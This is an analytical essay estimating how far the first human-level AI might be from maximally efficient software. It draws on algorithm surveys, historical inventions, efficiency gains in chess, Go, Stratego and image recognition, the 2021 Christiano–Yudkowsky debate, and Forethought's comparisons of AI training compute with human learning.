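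One of these problems is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed the obvious method of adding up every possible run, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years there were methods that took about n² and then n × log n steps, and in 1982 Jay Kadane found one that takes about n. In five years, the number of steps needed for a list of a million numbers had fallen by a factor of about a trillion. No later method can do much better, because any method has to read the whole list.

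Most families improved much less, and about half improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced a method whose steps multiplied with each extra item with one whose steps grew far more slowly. The median family improved by 15% a year on problems with a million items, enough to make a program about 270 times faster after 40 years. These rates are averages over long waits, since the typical family has had only one or two improvements since its first algorithm, some of them very large.

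The gain also depends on the size of the problem. Sherry and Thompson calculate that better algorithms for finding the nearest match to an item in a collection brought a 15-fold improvement with a hundred items and a four-million-fold improvement with a hundred million. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs also grows with scale.

A family that never improved may have started with the best possible algorithm, or researchers may have failed to find a better one. To tell these cases apart, *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) collected the known minimum number of steps for problems in the same survey. In 64% of the families, the best known algorithm already matches the minimum to within a constant factor. In another 15%, the remaining gap is small and grows more slowly than the size of the problem. Only four of the 113 families could still improve enough to turn an impractical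 calculation into an easy one.

Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, surveyed a slightly larger set of 118 families and found even less improvement in memory use. In nearly 80% of them, no later algorithm had improved on the first one's memory use. They suggest that memory may be harder to save than time, or that the first algorithm is more often close to the minimum. In 17% of the families, the fastest algorithm is not the one that uses the least memory, so a designer has to trade speed against memory. The best possible software for given chips may therefore depend on whether the chips are short of speed or memory.

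The 64% describes where the families stood in 2021, after decades of work, not the share of problems whose first algorithm was nearly perfect. The count is also generous. About 15% of the minimums depend on unproven conjectures, and textbooks favour problems that researchers have studied thoroughly. Liu counts a large class of very hard problems as finished if the best exact method takes exponentially many steps, which mathematicians expect of any exact method.

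The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is one of these. With 20 cities, there are about 10¹⁷ routes to check, but a method from 1962 needs only about 400 million steps, several hundred million times fewer. Despite this gain, Sherry and Thompson record no effective improvement for a family that moves from one exponential method to another, and Liu counts the problem as optimal.

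Both surveys also leave out methods that give approximate answers. Delivery companies rarely need the shortest route if they can quickly find one that is 1% longer. Neural networks are approximate throughout, so the surveys are better evidence of how widely headroom varies than of how much AI has.

| Early version | Measure | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Merge sort, 1945 | Comparisons needed to sort a million items | About 3% |
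| Nagasaki bomb, 1945 | Share of plutonium that reacted | About 6-fold |
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Work from a given amount of coal, at the same temperatures | About 40-fold |
| Hiroshima bomb, 1945 | Share of uranium that reacted | About 75-fold |
| Largest-sum problem, 1977 | Steps for a list of a million numbers | About a trillionfold |

### Choosing a fair comparison

Someone could pick the bottom row to argue that AI will have a lot of headroom, or the top row to argue that it will have none, but the selection is often less deliberate. Korzekwa's examples came mostly from a crowdsourced list of candidates for sudden progress, and the people who examined them favoured advances with clear measures of performance. He also excluded impressive capabilities that had not yet become useful outside scientific research. An invention that began badly and never improved would be unlikely to make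 such a list, so the inventions on it that began badly are mostly ones that got better.

Some technologies improve little after their early versions. Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 and left it in 2003 with no successor, and ordinary airliners cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 did in 1958. Sherry and Thompson's sample is less likely to leave out such cases, because textbooks include important problems whether or not anyone has made progress on them. About half of the problems in the sample have seen very little progress.

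The choice of measure can mislead as much as the choice of sample. The Nagasaki bomb used about a sixth of its fuel, so by that measure it could have improved only about sixfold. But the energy nuclear weapons released per kilogram of total weight rose a thousandfold in 15 years. Plutonium made up a tiny part of the Nagasaki bomb's nearly five tonnes, which left a lot of other weight to cut. Later weapons also used fusion, which is not subject to the limit on fission. Similarly, lasers are not subject to the limit on lamps, which become brighter mainly by getting hotter. A ceiling calculated for one method may be far too low if another method can do the same job.

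Another reason to doubt the comparison between lasers and AI is that years of neglect had left easy improvements to be made. AI Impacts found little sign that anyone before 1960 was trying to maximise peak intensity, the quantity that later grew quickly, and Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought that somebody could have built one by 1930. AI developers, by contrast, pay for every chip they use, so they have strong reasons to look for savings.

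It also matters whether an invention works on a new principle or is an established technology reaching a milestone that people care about. The laser was a new way of making light. When steamships began regular Atlantic crossings in 1838, however, steam engines had already been in use for 126 years, so these ships came late in the development of steam power.

The first human-level AI will probably resemble those steamships if it grows out of today's language models. Researchers have worked on neural networks since the 1950s and on transformers since 2017, and companies have spent enormous sums on both. Reaching human level would be a milestone in this long-running work, so much of the sudden acceleration that Korzekwa describes after a first version may already have happened. If the first human-level system instead depends on a new method that only a few people have studied, the laser is a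 better comparison.

But a mature technology can still be a long way from its limit. Ships' engines in the 1830s burned roughly nine pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, an efficiency of about 2%. By the 1890s they needed about a pound and a half, a sixfold improvement. The best Cornish pumping engines had been that efficient since the 1830s, but ships filled their boilers with sea water, and the salt made high pressures impractical. Much of the room for improvement at sea therefore lay in methods that already worked on land.

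Heavy spending does not guarantee an efficient first version either. The Manhattan Project cost about two billion dollars at the time, yet its designers chose a method for the Hiroshima bomb that wasted nearly 99% of the uranium, because they were confident it would work. A laboratory racing to build the first human-level AI might make a similar choice and use extra chips to save time. Given the history of steam engines and fission bombs, it would not be surprising if even a well-funded project left room for a tenfold or hundredfold improvement in efficiency. That history gives less support to the idea that the pace of progress will change suddenly when AI reaches human level.

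### The argument over prototypes

In September 2021 several AI risk researchers discussed in writing whether such histories can tell us anything about AI. Paul Christiano argued that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered economically, and that this is normal because most inventions take a lot of work to make valuable. He said that when the possible rewards are large, many people do that work, so progress on what they care about tends to be gradual.

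Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, said Christiano's view implied that AI's Wright brothers moment had already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well at recognising images in 2012. The AI that eventually transforms the world would then be like a commercial airliner, built by a large industry after years of improvements.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Eliezer Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that the first general AI systems would be poor compared with later ones, but denied that this made them weak in absolute terms. He argued that what a prototype can do depends on how it works, and that no physical law makes all prototypes equally weak. Suppose an alien had told someone in 1800 that new physics would one day make possible a bomb that could destroy a city. Even a little uncertain reasoning about physics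 would help that person estimate the bomb's power more than a long list of disappointing steam engines and telescopes would. Bensinger thought the relevant evidence about general intelligence was humans, who do particle physics and biochemistry although their ancestors never needed either.

Bensinger is right that how far a first version is from the best possible design is a separate question from how useful it is. The Hiroshima bomb wasted nearly all its fuel, yet weight for weight it was about 3,400 times as powerful as TNT. Newcomen's steam engine was about as far from its limit, but it was worth running mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. An estimate that the first human-level AI could be made 50 times better would therefore not show whether it would be far more powerful than what came before, like the bomb, or worth using in only a few places, like the engine.

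Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that history still provides a starting probability. If one in 20 comparable technologies had a sudden, large effect on the world, a forecaster should start at about 5% for a new technology and then adjust for its details. Learning that a bomb will use entirely new physics should raise the figure considerably, but Shah saw no comparable reason to raise it for AI. The human brain did not seem to him fundamentally different from the neural networks of the time, and human level seemed no more special a threshold for AI than ten metres had been for the length of bridges.

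He compared the problem to a claim that Alice, a stranger, has a fake skeleton hidden in her house. We can reasonably give this a probability below 10%, since few people have one, but the probability should rise a lot if we learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Bensinger compared it to being in a bookshop, where someone should disregard the fact that most shops don't sell books.

Both comparisons are sound, and the two men essentially agreed on how to use a base rate. They disagreed about whether "general intelligence" is a detail that should override one. Shah's 5% was only an illustration and concerned sudden impact rather than headroom, but the same method works for headroom. An estimator can start with a broad range of past cases, then narrow it using what is known about the particular AI system, such as how wastefully it learns.

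Yudkowsky doubted that the starting range was of much use. He argued that nobody could have predicted from trends in travel that the Wright Flyer would fly when earlier machines had not. A smooth story that historians fit to the event afterwards would not necessarily have helped anyone beforehand. He thought AI still lacked some large insights, and that progress could be rapid once somebody found them. Christiano replied that people who expect trends to continue are right about batteries, solar panels and microscopes almost every year, and that anyone who makes an exception for AI should be able to explain what is different about it.

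Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, defended a more limited use of history. Even if steam engines and minds have nothing in common physically, the same kind of people invent them. Past inventions can therefore show how rare great insights are, and whether people tend to exaggerate how different a new technology is from the one before it. But AI might eventually do the inventing, as in I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, and past inventions would then be a less useful guide.

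Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for an event that would favour one view over the other before it was too late to matter. Yudkowsky suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before AI had noticeably sped up the world economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year. Yudkowsky roughly estimated the chance of a proof before AI ended the world at 40% if the world ended within about five years, and 65% if it ended later.

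The proof came in November 2026, when world growth was still far below 7%. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found it by working with the company's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed all 17 million lines with several proof-checking programs. It is debatable whether a proof by a mathematician and a model together counts as automated. Even if it does, Yudkowsky had thought the event at most about twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should move an undecided observer only slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. The day after giving his estimate, Christiano had also said that such a proof would not surprise him much, because it was unclear how hard formal mathematics would be for AI compared with economically useful work.

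## What happened after AI first matched people at a single task

Computer programs have matched the best people at chess, Go and a few other tasks, and later programs have reached the same standard at much lower cost. These programs resemble human-level AI more than steam engines do, and we can often compare old and new software on the same hardware.

For each task, we need the first system at top human level, a later system of the same strength, and the compute each one used. We have to count the compute for training and for playing separately, because a new design may reduce one without reducing the other. Games have a precise measure of strength, the Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them.

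### Chess

IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. It had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips that could only play chess. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, by one of its designers (Hsu, 1999), traces the approach to a late-1970s program that suggested raw speed might work better than imitating human thought. According to Coding Horror's *Chess*, Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, or about 36 billion in the three minutes each player had for an average move.

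*Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 blog post, limited a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, to the number of positions that old computers could have examined. At the limit for a 1994 home computer processor, the program matched Kasparov's rating, and the post estimated a 100- to 1,000-fold reduction in computation compared with older programs. A 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used speeds measured on old machines and moved the date to 1997. The programs people ran on home computers at the time reached that level in about 2006. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 to 24 months, the nine years from 1997 to 2006 account for a factor of only 20 to 60.

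However, the follow-up's measurements suggest a larger saving. On a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, Stockfish 8 examined 6,200 positions a second, or 1.1 million in three minutes. With that many positions per move, its rating was about 3200, far above Kasparov's 2851. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of the saving, somewhere between tens and hundreds of times.

The reduction in positions examined is much larger. Stockfish 8 needed to examine roughly 80,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level, about 400,000 times fewer than Deep Blue did. This overstates the saving in computation, because Deep Blue's special chips used very little computation per position. The comparison is also rough, because ratings from computer tournaments convert only loosely to human ones. But most of the improvement clearly came from better judgement of positions and better search, which drops unpromising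 lines early.

Chess software was still improving quickly two decades after Deep Blue. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021, in fast games. This means efficiency doubled about every 19 months. Stockfish 14 was rated 3745 in 2021, while the highest rating any person has achieved is 2882.

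Which software is best also depends on the hardware. Chess programs built around large neural networks can beat conventional ones on modern machines, but on slow 1990s processors, one such program needed about twice as much computation as the conventional Stockfish 8 to reach the same strength.

### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international Go titles, in March 2016. It had learned partly from the games of human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead and pick a better move. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the results of the games. This makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*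 (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days it beat that version 100–0.

AlphaGo Zero played its matches on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, a figure that opens the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). The earlier version used 48. People often cite this drop as a huge saving in hardware, but training took far more than four chips. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that would keep about 1,500 machines busy for three days. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, also credit better hardware for part of the fall in power use from one version of AlphaGo to the next.

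To measure how much the architecture contributed, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and gave them the same search. Using a residual network, in which each group of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, added over 600 Elo points. Using one network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, instead of AlphaGo's two, added about 600 more.

Search added even more strength, raising the final network's rating from 3,055, when it simply played its first choice, to 5,185. Better training had made the network, even without search, nearly as strong as the 2015 AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144 and had beaten the European champion using search on 176 graphics processors (GPUs).

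Learning without human games added less to AlphaGo Zero's strength than the publicity suggested. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but with human games and some hand-designed inputs. It was rated 4,858, which was 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee and 327 below AlphaGo Zero.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives the clearest figures on training compute. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, took about 74 GPU-years to train. Wu's program, KataGo, became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 1.4 GPU-years on the same type of chip, about one-fiftieth as much.

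Wu removed the improvements one at a time in shorter training runs to see how much each had sped up training. The only change to the architecture, which let the network take the whole board into account, made training 1.6 times faster. The speedups from four changes to the training method multiply to about 3.7. In one of them, KataGo learns to predict who will own each point on the board at the end, as well as who will win, so a lost game helps identify which area the network misjudged. Extra inputs and shortcuts specific to Go gave a factor of 1.55. Together these come to about 9, which leaves a factor of five or six to explain. Wu suspects the improvements helped more in the full run, and attributes some of the remainder to engineering.

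Wu's figure for KataGo's reduction in training compute over earlier programs is less than two orders of magnitude, though *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes it as "several orders of magnitude". The same paper shows that a superhuman program can still be far from perfect. By then KataGo had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long as in Wu's test, yet the researchers trained an opponent that beat it by exploiting its blind spots.

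### Image recognition and Atari

Image recognition has no opponent and no simulator, so its history may be a better guide to more ordinary tasks. The standard test is ImageNet, in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows. In 2012 AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, slightly lower than a typical untrained person's, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020). In 2015 a deep residual network reached 4.5%, below the 5.1% error rate of a person who had practised on the categories.

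*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 a network called EfficientNet could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training computation. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much computation. Hernandez and Brown attribute the reduction mainly to better architectures. They also point out that AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy two thirds of the way through training, and that the reduction would have been 30-fold if its makers had stopped there.

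However, AlexNet was far less accurate than a trained person. The 2015 network ResNet-50 came much closer, and the computation needed to train a network to its accuracy fell tenfold by 2019. In a public contest, the price of training to that accuracy fell much further, from $2,323 to $12.60, because contestants also benefited from cheaper computing and used their chips more fully.

The underlying rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance every nine months, with a 95% interval of four to 25 months. Over seven years, halving every 25 months would reduce the computation about tenfold, while halving every four months would reduce it about two-million-fold.

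The Atari video games mainly test sample efficiency. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN, the first well-known program to combine deep networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), scored more than 75% as much as a professional games tester on 29 of 49 games. It needed about 38 days of play per game, or 200 million frames, which *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes as a widely recognised standard for training. A stricter test, explained in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026), allows only 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. In 2021 EfficientZero came close to DQN's overall performance within that limit, using 500 times less play. It learned a model of each game and searched within it to plan its moves, which takes much more computation per frame.

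Overall scores hide large gaps between programs and people on particular games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) gives results for four recent programs after two hours of play. On the game Alien, the best of them scored about 1,200, compared with 7,128 for a person and 185 for random play, which puts it only 15% of the way from random play to the human score.

### Stratego and Generals.io

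Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces from the other. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reported that DeepMind's DeepNash had reached human expert level. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a popular website and came third in its rankings. In 2025 a program called Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

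In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put the cost of training Ataraxos at under $8,000, compared with $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Part of that 500-fold saving came from newer chips. Software improvements alone cut the number of practice games about 30-fold. Most of the system's strength came from training, since search during play added only about 120 Elo points while using about 300 times as much computation per move.

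DeepNash was not at top human level, so this does not show the enormous headroom it seems to. Sokota and colleagues point out that most of the strongest players had left the website before DeepNash was tested there, and that DeepNash lost to most of the top-ranked opponents it faced at the 2023 world championship. Ataraxos is therefore the first system to reach top human level, and nobody yet knows how much its successors will save.

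The first superhuman system at a task can also need little compute, when methods developed for other tasks carry over to it. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for an online strategy game in seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier program from two of the same researchers only reached the top 25, even though it had learned from expert games and hand-designed rewards, which the new one did not use. The new program used two techniques that had worked in Ataraxos: training only on the most informative moves, and playing with an average of the network's recent parameters.

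| Task | Earlier system and its level | Later system | Saving | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, playing | Home computer programs, about 2006: world champion | Stockfish 8, 2016 | Tens to hundreds of times less computation | 10 |
| Chess, playing | Stockfish 3, 2013: superhuman | Stockfish 13, 2021 | 32 times less computation | 8 |
| Go, playing | AlphaGo, 2016: top human | AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 12 times fewer chips, and much stronger | 1.5 |
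| Go, training | DeepMind's 2017 method, as reproduced in ELF OpenGo: superhuman | KataGo, 2019 | 50 times less GPU time | 1 to 2 |
| Image recognition, training | AlexNet, 2012: untrained person | EfficientNet, 2019 | 44 times less computation | 7 |
| Image recognition, training | ResNet-50, 2015: near a trained person | Best network of 2019 | 10 times less computation | 4 |
| Atari, training | DQN, 2015: games tester, on some games | EfficientZero, 2021 | 500 times less play | 6 |
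| Stratego, training | DeepNash, 2022: below top human | Ataraxos, 2025 | 30 times fewer games, 500 times lower cost, and stronger | 3 |

### The width of the human range

"Human level" covers a wide range of ability, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts has studied how long programs take to cross it. Her *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) found that chess programs spent about four decades beating steadily better players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 49 years, from a program at beginner level in 1957 to one whose rating passed Kasparov's in 2006. It doesn't count Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. The 1957 date is uncertain because it comes from a chart with no stated source.

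*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts that time at more than 30 years, so progress in Go was not dramatically faster overall than in chess. It was faster once AI had matched the best human players. AlphaGo's successors gained 1,446 points on DeepMind's scale in the 19 months after the match with Lee, while the top computer chess rating took 14 years after 2006 to gain about 650.

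Part of this contrast comes from how DeepMind calculated the ratings. Ratings based on matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate progress. Stockfish gained 631 points between versions 3 and 13 in its developers' own tests, but only 379 on a rating list that includes many other programs. If DeepMind's figures were inflated as much, the true gain in Go would be closer to 870 points, which is still very fast progress.

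In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano estimated that AlphaGo Zero had put Go about ten years ahead of its earlier trend. He thought this was possible because so few people had worked on Go before. Chess gives some support to his explanation, since programmers had worked on it for decades and nearly the same method made much less difference there. DeepMind applied the method to chess in 2017 and reached a rating of just under 3500, as far as AI Impacts could tell from an unclear chart. Two years later, the best program on the Swedish rating list had a rating of 3529.

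Other tasks vary just as widely. AI Impacts gives over 30 years for draughts and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, though the StarCraft figure only runs to high professional level. AI took three years to go from the untrained to the trained human standard in image recognition.

Grace gives two reasons why general AI might cross the range faster than chess programs did. Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in board games, while general AI may depend more on better algorithms or more data. Human thinking may also benefit more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware, and Grace roughly estimates that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. That estimate extends a weak correlation between brain size and intelligence far beyond the sizes of real brains, and Grace treats it as only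 suggestive.

Because the range is so wide, an estimate of headroom depends heavily on the starting point. In chess, a program at beginner level had about 2,000 rating points to gain before it matched the best person, and programs have since gained about 900 more.

### What carries over to general systems

Where the earlier system was at or near top human level, later software cut the computation needed by a factor of between ten and a few hundred, usually within ten years. That range is a reasonable first guess for human-level AI. For these tasks, it is a lower bound on the possible improvement, because none of the later systems is known to be close to the best possible design. But the choice of cases probably favours fast improvers, as it did with inventions. Hernandez and Brown note that Grace warned in 2013 that such figures are probably optimistic.

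Games are unusually easy to improve at. Their rules are exact, so a computer can generate as much practice as it has time for, and every game ends with a clear result. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games only because the rules determine who has won. Straka and colleagues rewrote their game's simulator to run 78 times faster on the same processor, but clinical trials and business negotiations can't be sped up that way. Mathematics with automatic proof-checking and programming with good tests are the general skills most like games, so savings on the scale of KataGo's seem most likely there.

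Savings also don't always transfer from one task to another. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which took KataGo as its model, warns that the best way to divide computation in Go may not be the best in chess. A general system has to keep thousands of skills at once, and a trick like KataGo's special inputs for Go would improve only one of them.

When few people have worked on a technology, they can leave easy savings for others to find, as happened with the laser. Three people built AlexNet, and Wu wrote the KataGo paper alone. The companies closest to human-level AI employ thousands of people and will have found many such savings before they reach it. This is a reason to expect less room for improvement than in Go, perhaps closer to the tenfold saving that followed ResNet-50. ResNet-50 came three years after AlexNet, which had drawn a large research community to image recognition.

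## Comparing AI training with human learning

The human brain is the only learner we know of that has reached human level at everything people do, so it is a natural benchmark. We can estimate how far an AI is from the brain by comparing the computation used to train the AI with the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession. Estimating how far the brain is from the best possible design is a separate and much harder task.

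The most detailed estimate is in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They conclude that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (a factor of a million to ten quadrillion) after AI takes over AI research. The efficiency gains in chess, Go and image recognition were far smaller, usually between tenfold and a few hundredfold, but programmers made those gains within about ten years, whereas Forethought is estimating the distance to the limit.

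### From the AI to the brain

Forethought puts human lifetime learning at 10²⁴ FLOP. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so this implies about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for the brain. That rate is uncertain, because neurons don't do arithmetic and people disagree about which of their activities matter. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second is enough to match the brain, but his main method gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Lifetime learning could therefore take anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

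The AI in Forethought's estimate can do all of an AI company's research, with each researcher replaced by 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. This AI might still be worse than people at other work, so it could arrive somewhat before AI that matches people generally. In what Forethought calls "a very toy calculation", training the research AI takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 10,000 times as much computation as a person performs while growing up. The AI therefore starts four orders of magnitude behind the brain. Forethought widens this to a range of two to six because both amounts of computation are uncertain.

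The calculation also assumes that the trained AI does as much work per FLOP as a human expert, which may underestimate the AI. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 200 billion FLOP per token, so one brain's worth of computation would produce 5,000 tokens a second. If a day's work takes a million tokens, that would match the output of well over a hundred people. Developers also often train a small model for much longer than the cheapest training recipe requires, because a small model costs less to run, so some of the extra training isn't waste. A model also learns dozens of languages and most academic subjects, while a human expert learns one or two fields.

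Even so, the brain seems to be the better learner. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of what Forethought estimates for a person's first 30 years, but Chinchilla could not have done a researcher's job.

Each tenfold increase in the computation needed to train the first human-level AI adds one order of magnitude to the gap. Forethought's own estimates of the gap are sensitive to assumptions about this computation. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought published five months earlier, assumed that training computation would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That gave 10²⁹ FLOP and a gap of five orders of magnitude.

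Companies now rarely publish how much computation they use to train their largest models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each of the roughly 100,000 processors used to train GPT-6 Astra can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and achieves 35% of that, 100 days of training comes to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A reasonable guess for the largest training runs of 2026 is therefore around 10²⁷ FLOP.

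| Computation to train the first system | Example | Gap to human learning, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | A new method on modest hardware | 1 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Roughly the largest runs of 2026 | 3 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | Forethought, August 2025 | 4 |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | Forethought, March 2025 | 5 |

If Greg Brockman is right that AI has already reached human level, the gap is about three. If the first human-level system comes in 2028 or later and needs a training run ten times as large, the gap is about four. The estimate should include all the computation that went into the system. Generating artificial training text and letting the model practise on problems can take a large share of the total, and leaving them out makes the AI look like a better learner than it is.

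The table also shows that an AI built by brute force starts further from the ceiling than one built through insight. Suppose one laboratory uses ordinary methods on a very large cluster and needs 10²⁹ FLOP, while another finds a much better learning method and needs only 10²⁵. If the ceiling is equally far above the brain in both cases, better software could still improve the first laboratory's efficiency by four more orders of magnitude than the second's.

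The brute-force system would not necessarily improve faster, though. If somebody already owns a cluster capable of 10²⁹ FLOP, the laboratory with the better method can rent it and get 10,000 times as much computation, perhaps within weeks, while the brute-force laboratory would have to discover better methods. Renting chips doesn't count as headroom, but it could change the world just as much. A forecaster who expects human-level AI to come from an insight on modest hardware should predict less headroom, but should not conclude that progress will be slow.

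### What children and models learn from

The gap looks larger when we compare how many words people and AI models learn from instead of how much computation they use. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many.

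But the child's brain does far more computation for each word. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, it performs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 13 years, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for every word. Chinchilla used about 6 × 10¹¹ per word, several thousand times less. The comparison is rough, because much of the child's computation is for seeing and moving, but it shows that brains and language models balance data and computation differently. Text has been cheap for AI companies and chips expensive, so they have had good reason to use more text and less computation per word. A child can't do the same, because it can't speed up the supply of conversation.

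Children also learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. The optic nerves have about two million fibres. If each carries one byte a second, they supply about 10¹⁴ bytes over a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up roughly 6 × 10¹³ bytes. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and people born blind learn to talk and reason well, so sight can't be the main reason children need so little text.

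Large models train on far more text than a child encounters partly because they have more to learn. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, the best models trained on 100 million words beat some trained on trillions of words in tests of grammar and language understanding, partly by rereading the same text many times. A child-sized amount of text seems to be enough to learn much of a language, but it cannot contain all the law, medicine and chemistry that a large model knows. Therefore, even if a model trains on 100,000 times as much text as a child encounters, that doesn't mean a better method could teach it everything it knows from 100,000 times less text.

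### Whether to count evolution

A common objection to using the brain as a yardstick is that its training started long before birth, through hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy estimated the computation in all the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If we count this as part of human training, an AI trained with 10²⁸ FLOP is already 13 orders of magnitude more efficient than people. Leaving it out makes the AI four orders of magnitude less efficient, so this choice changes the result by 17 orders of magnitude.

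It is better to leave evolution's computation out when estimating headroom, because headroom depends on how good a design can be. Evolution used that computation to find the brain's design, and running and teaching a brain takes much less once the design exists. Evolution's computation matters more to the question of how quickly anyone could find such a design. It doesn't settle that question, because engineers can reason about designs, copy them from brains and test them in days, while evolution had to wait a generation for each trial.

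Evolution also could not have passed on much detailed knowledge. Forethought notes that the genome holds no more than about a billion bits, and the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons. Even at one bit per synapse, the genome could set only one connection in 100,000. Evolution must therefore supply mostly architecture and rules for learning, while most of the content comes from experience.

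Still, a billion well-chosen bits can greatly reduce how much a learner has to learn. If babies are born expecting solid objects to persist and other people to have goals, they don't have to discover this from data. A designer who copied only the brain's learning rule might therefore need far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The objection gives good reason to doubt that matching human efficiency will be easy, but it doesn't justify leaving the brain out of the comparison.

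### From the brain to the ceiling

A learner as good as the brain would still be some distance from the best possible one. Forethought lists seven reasons and gives a range for each. Half an order of magnitude in the table is a factor of about three.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a brain-sized learner | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
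| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| A better learning algorithm than blind evolution found | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Faster communication between minds | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

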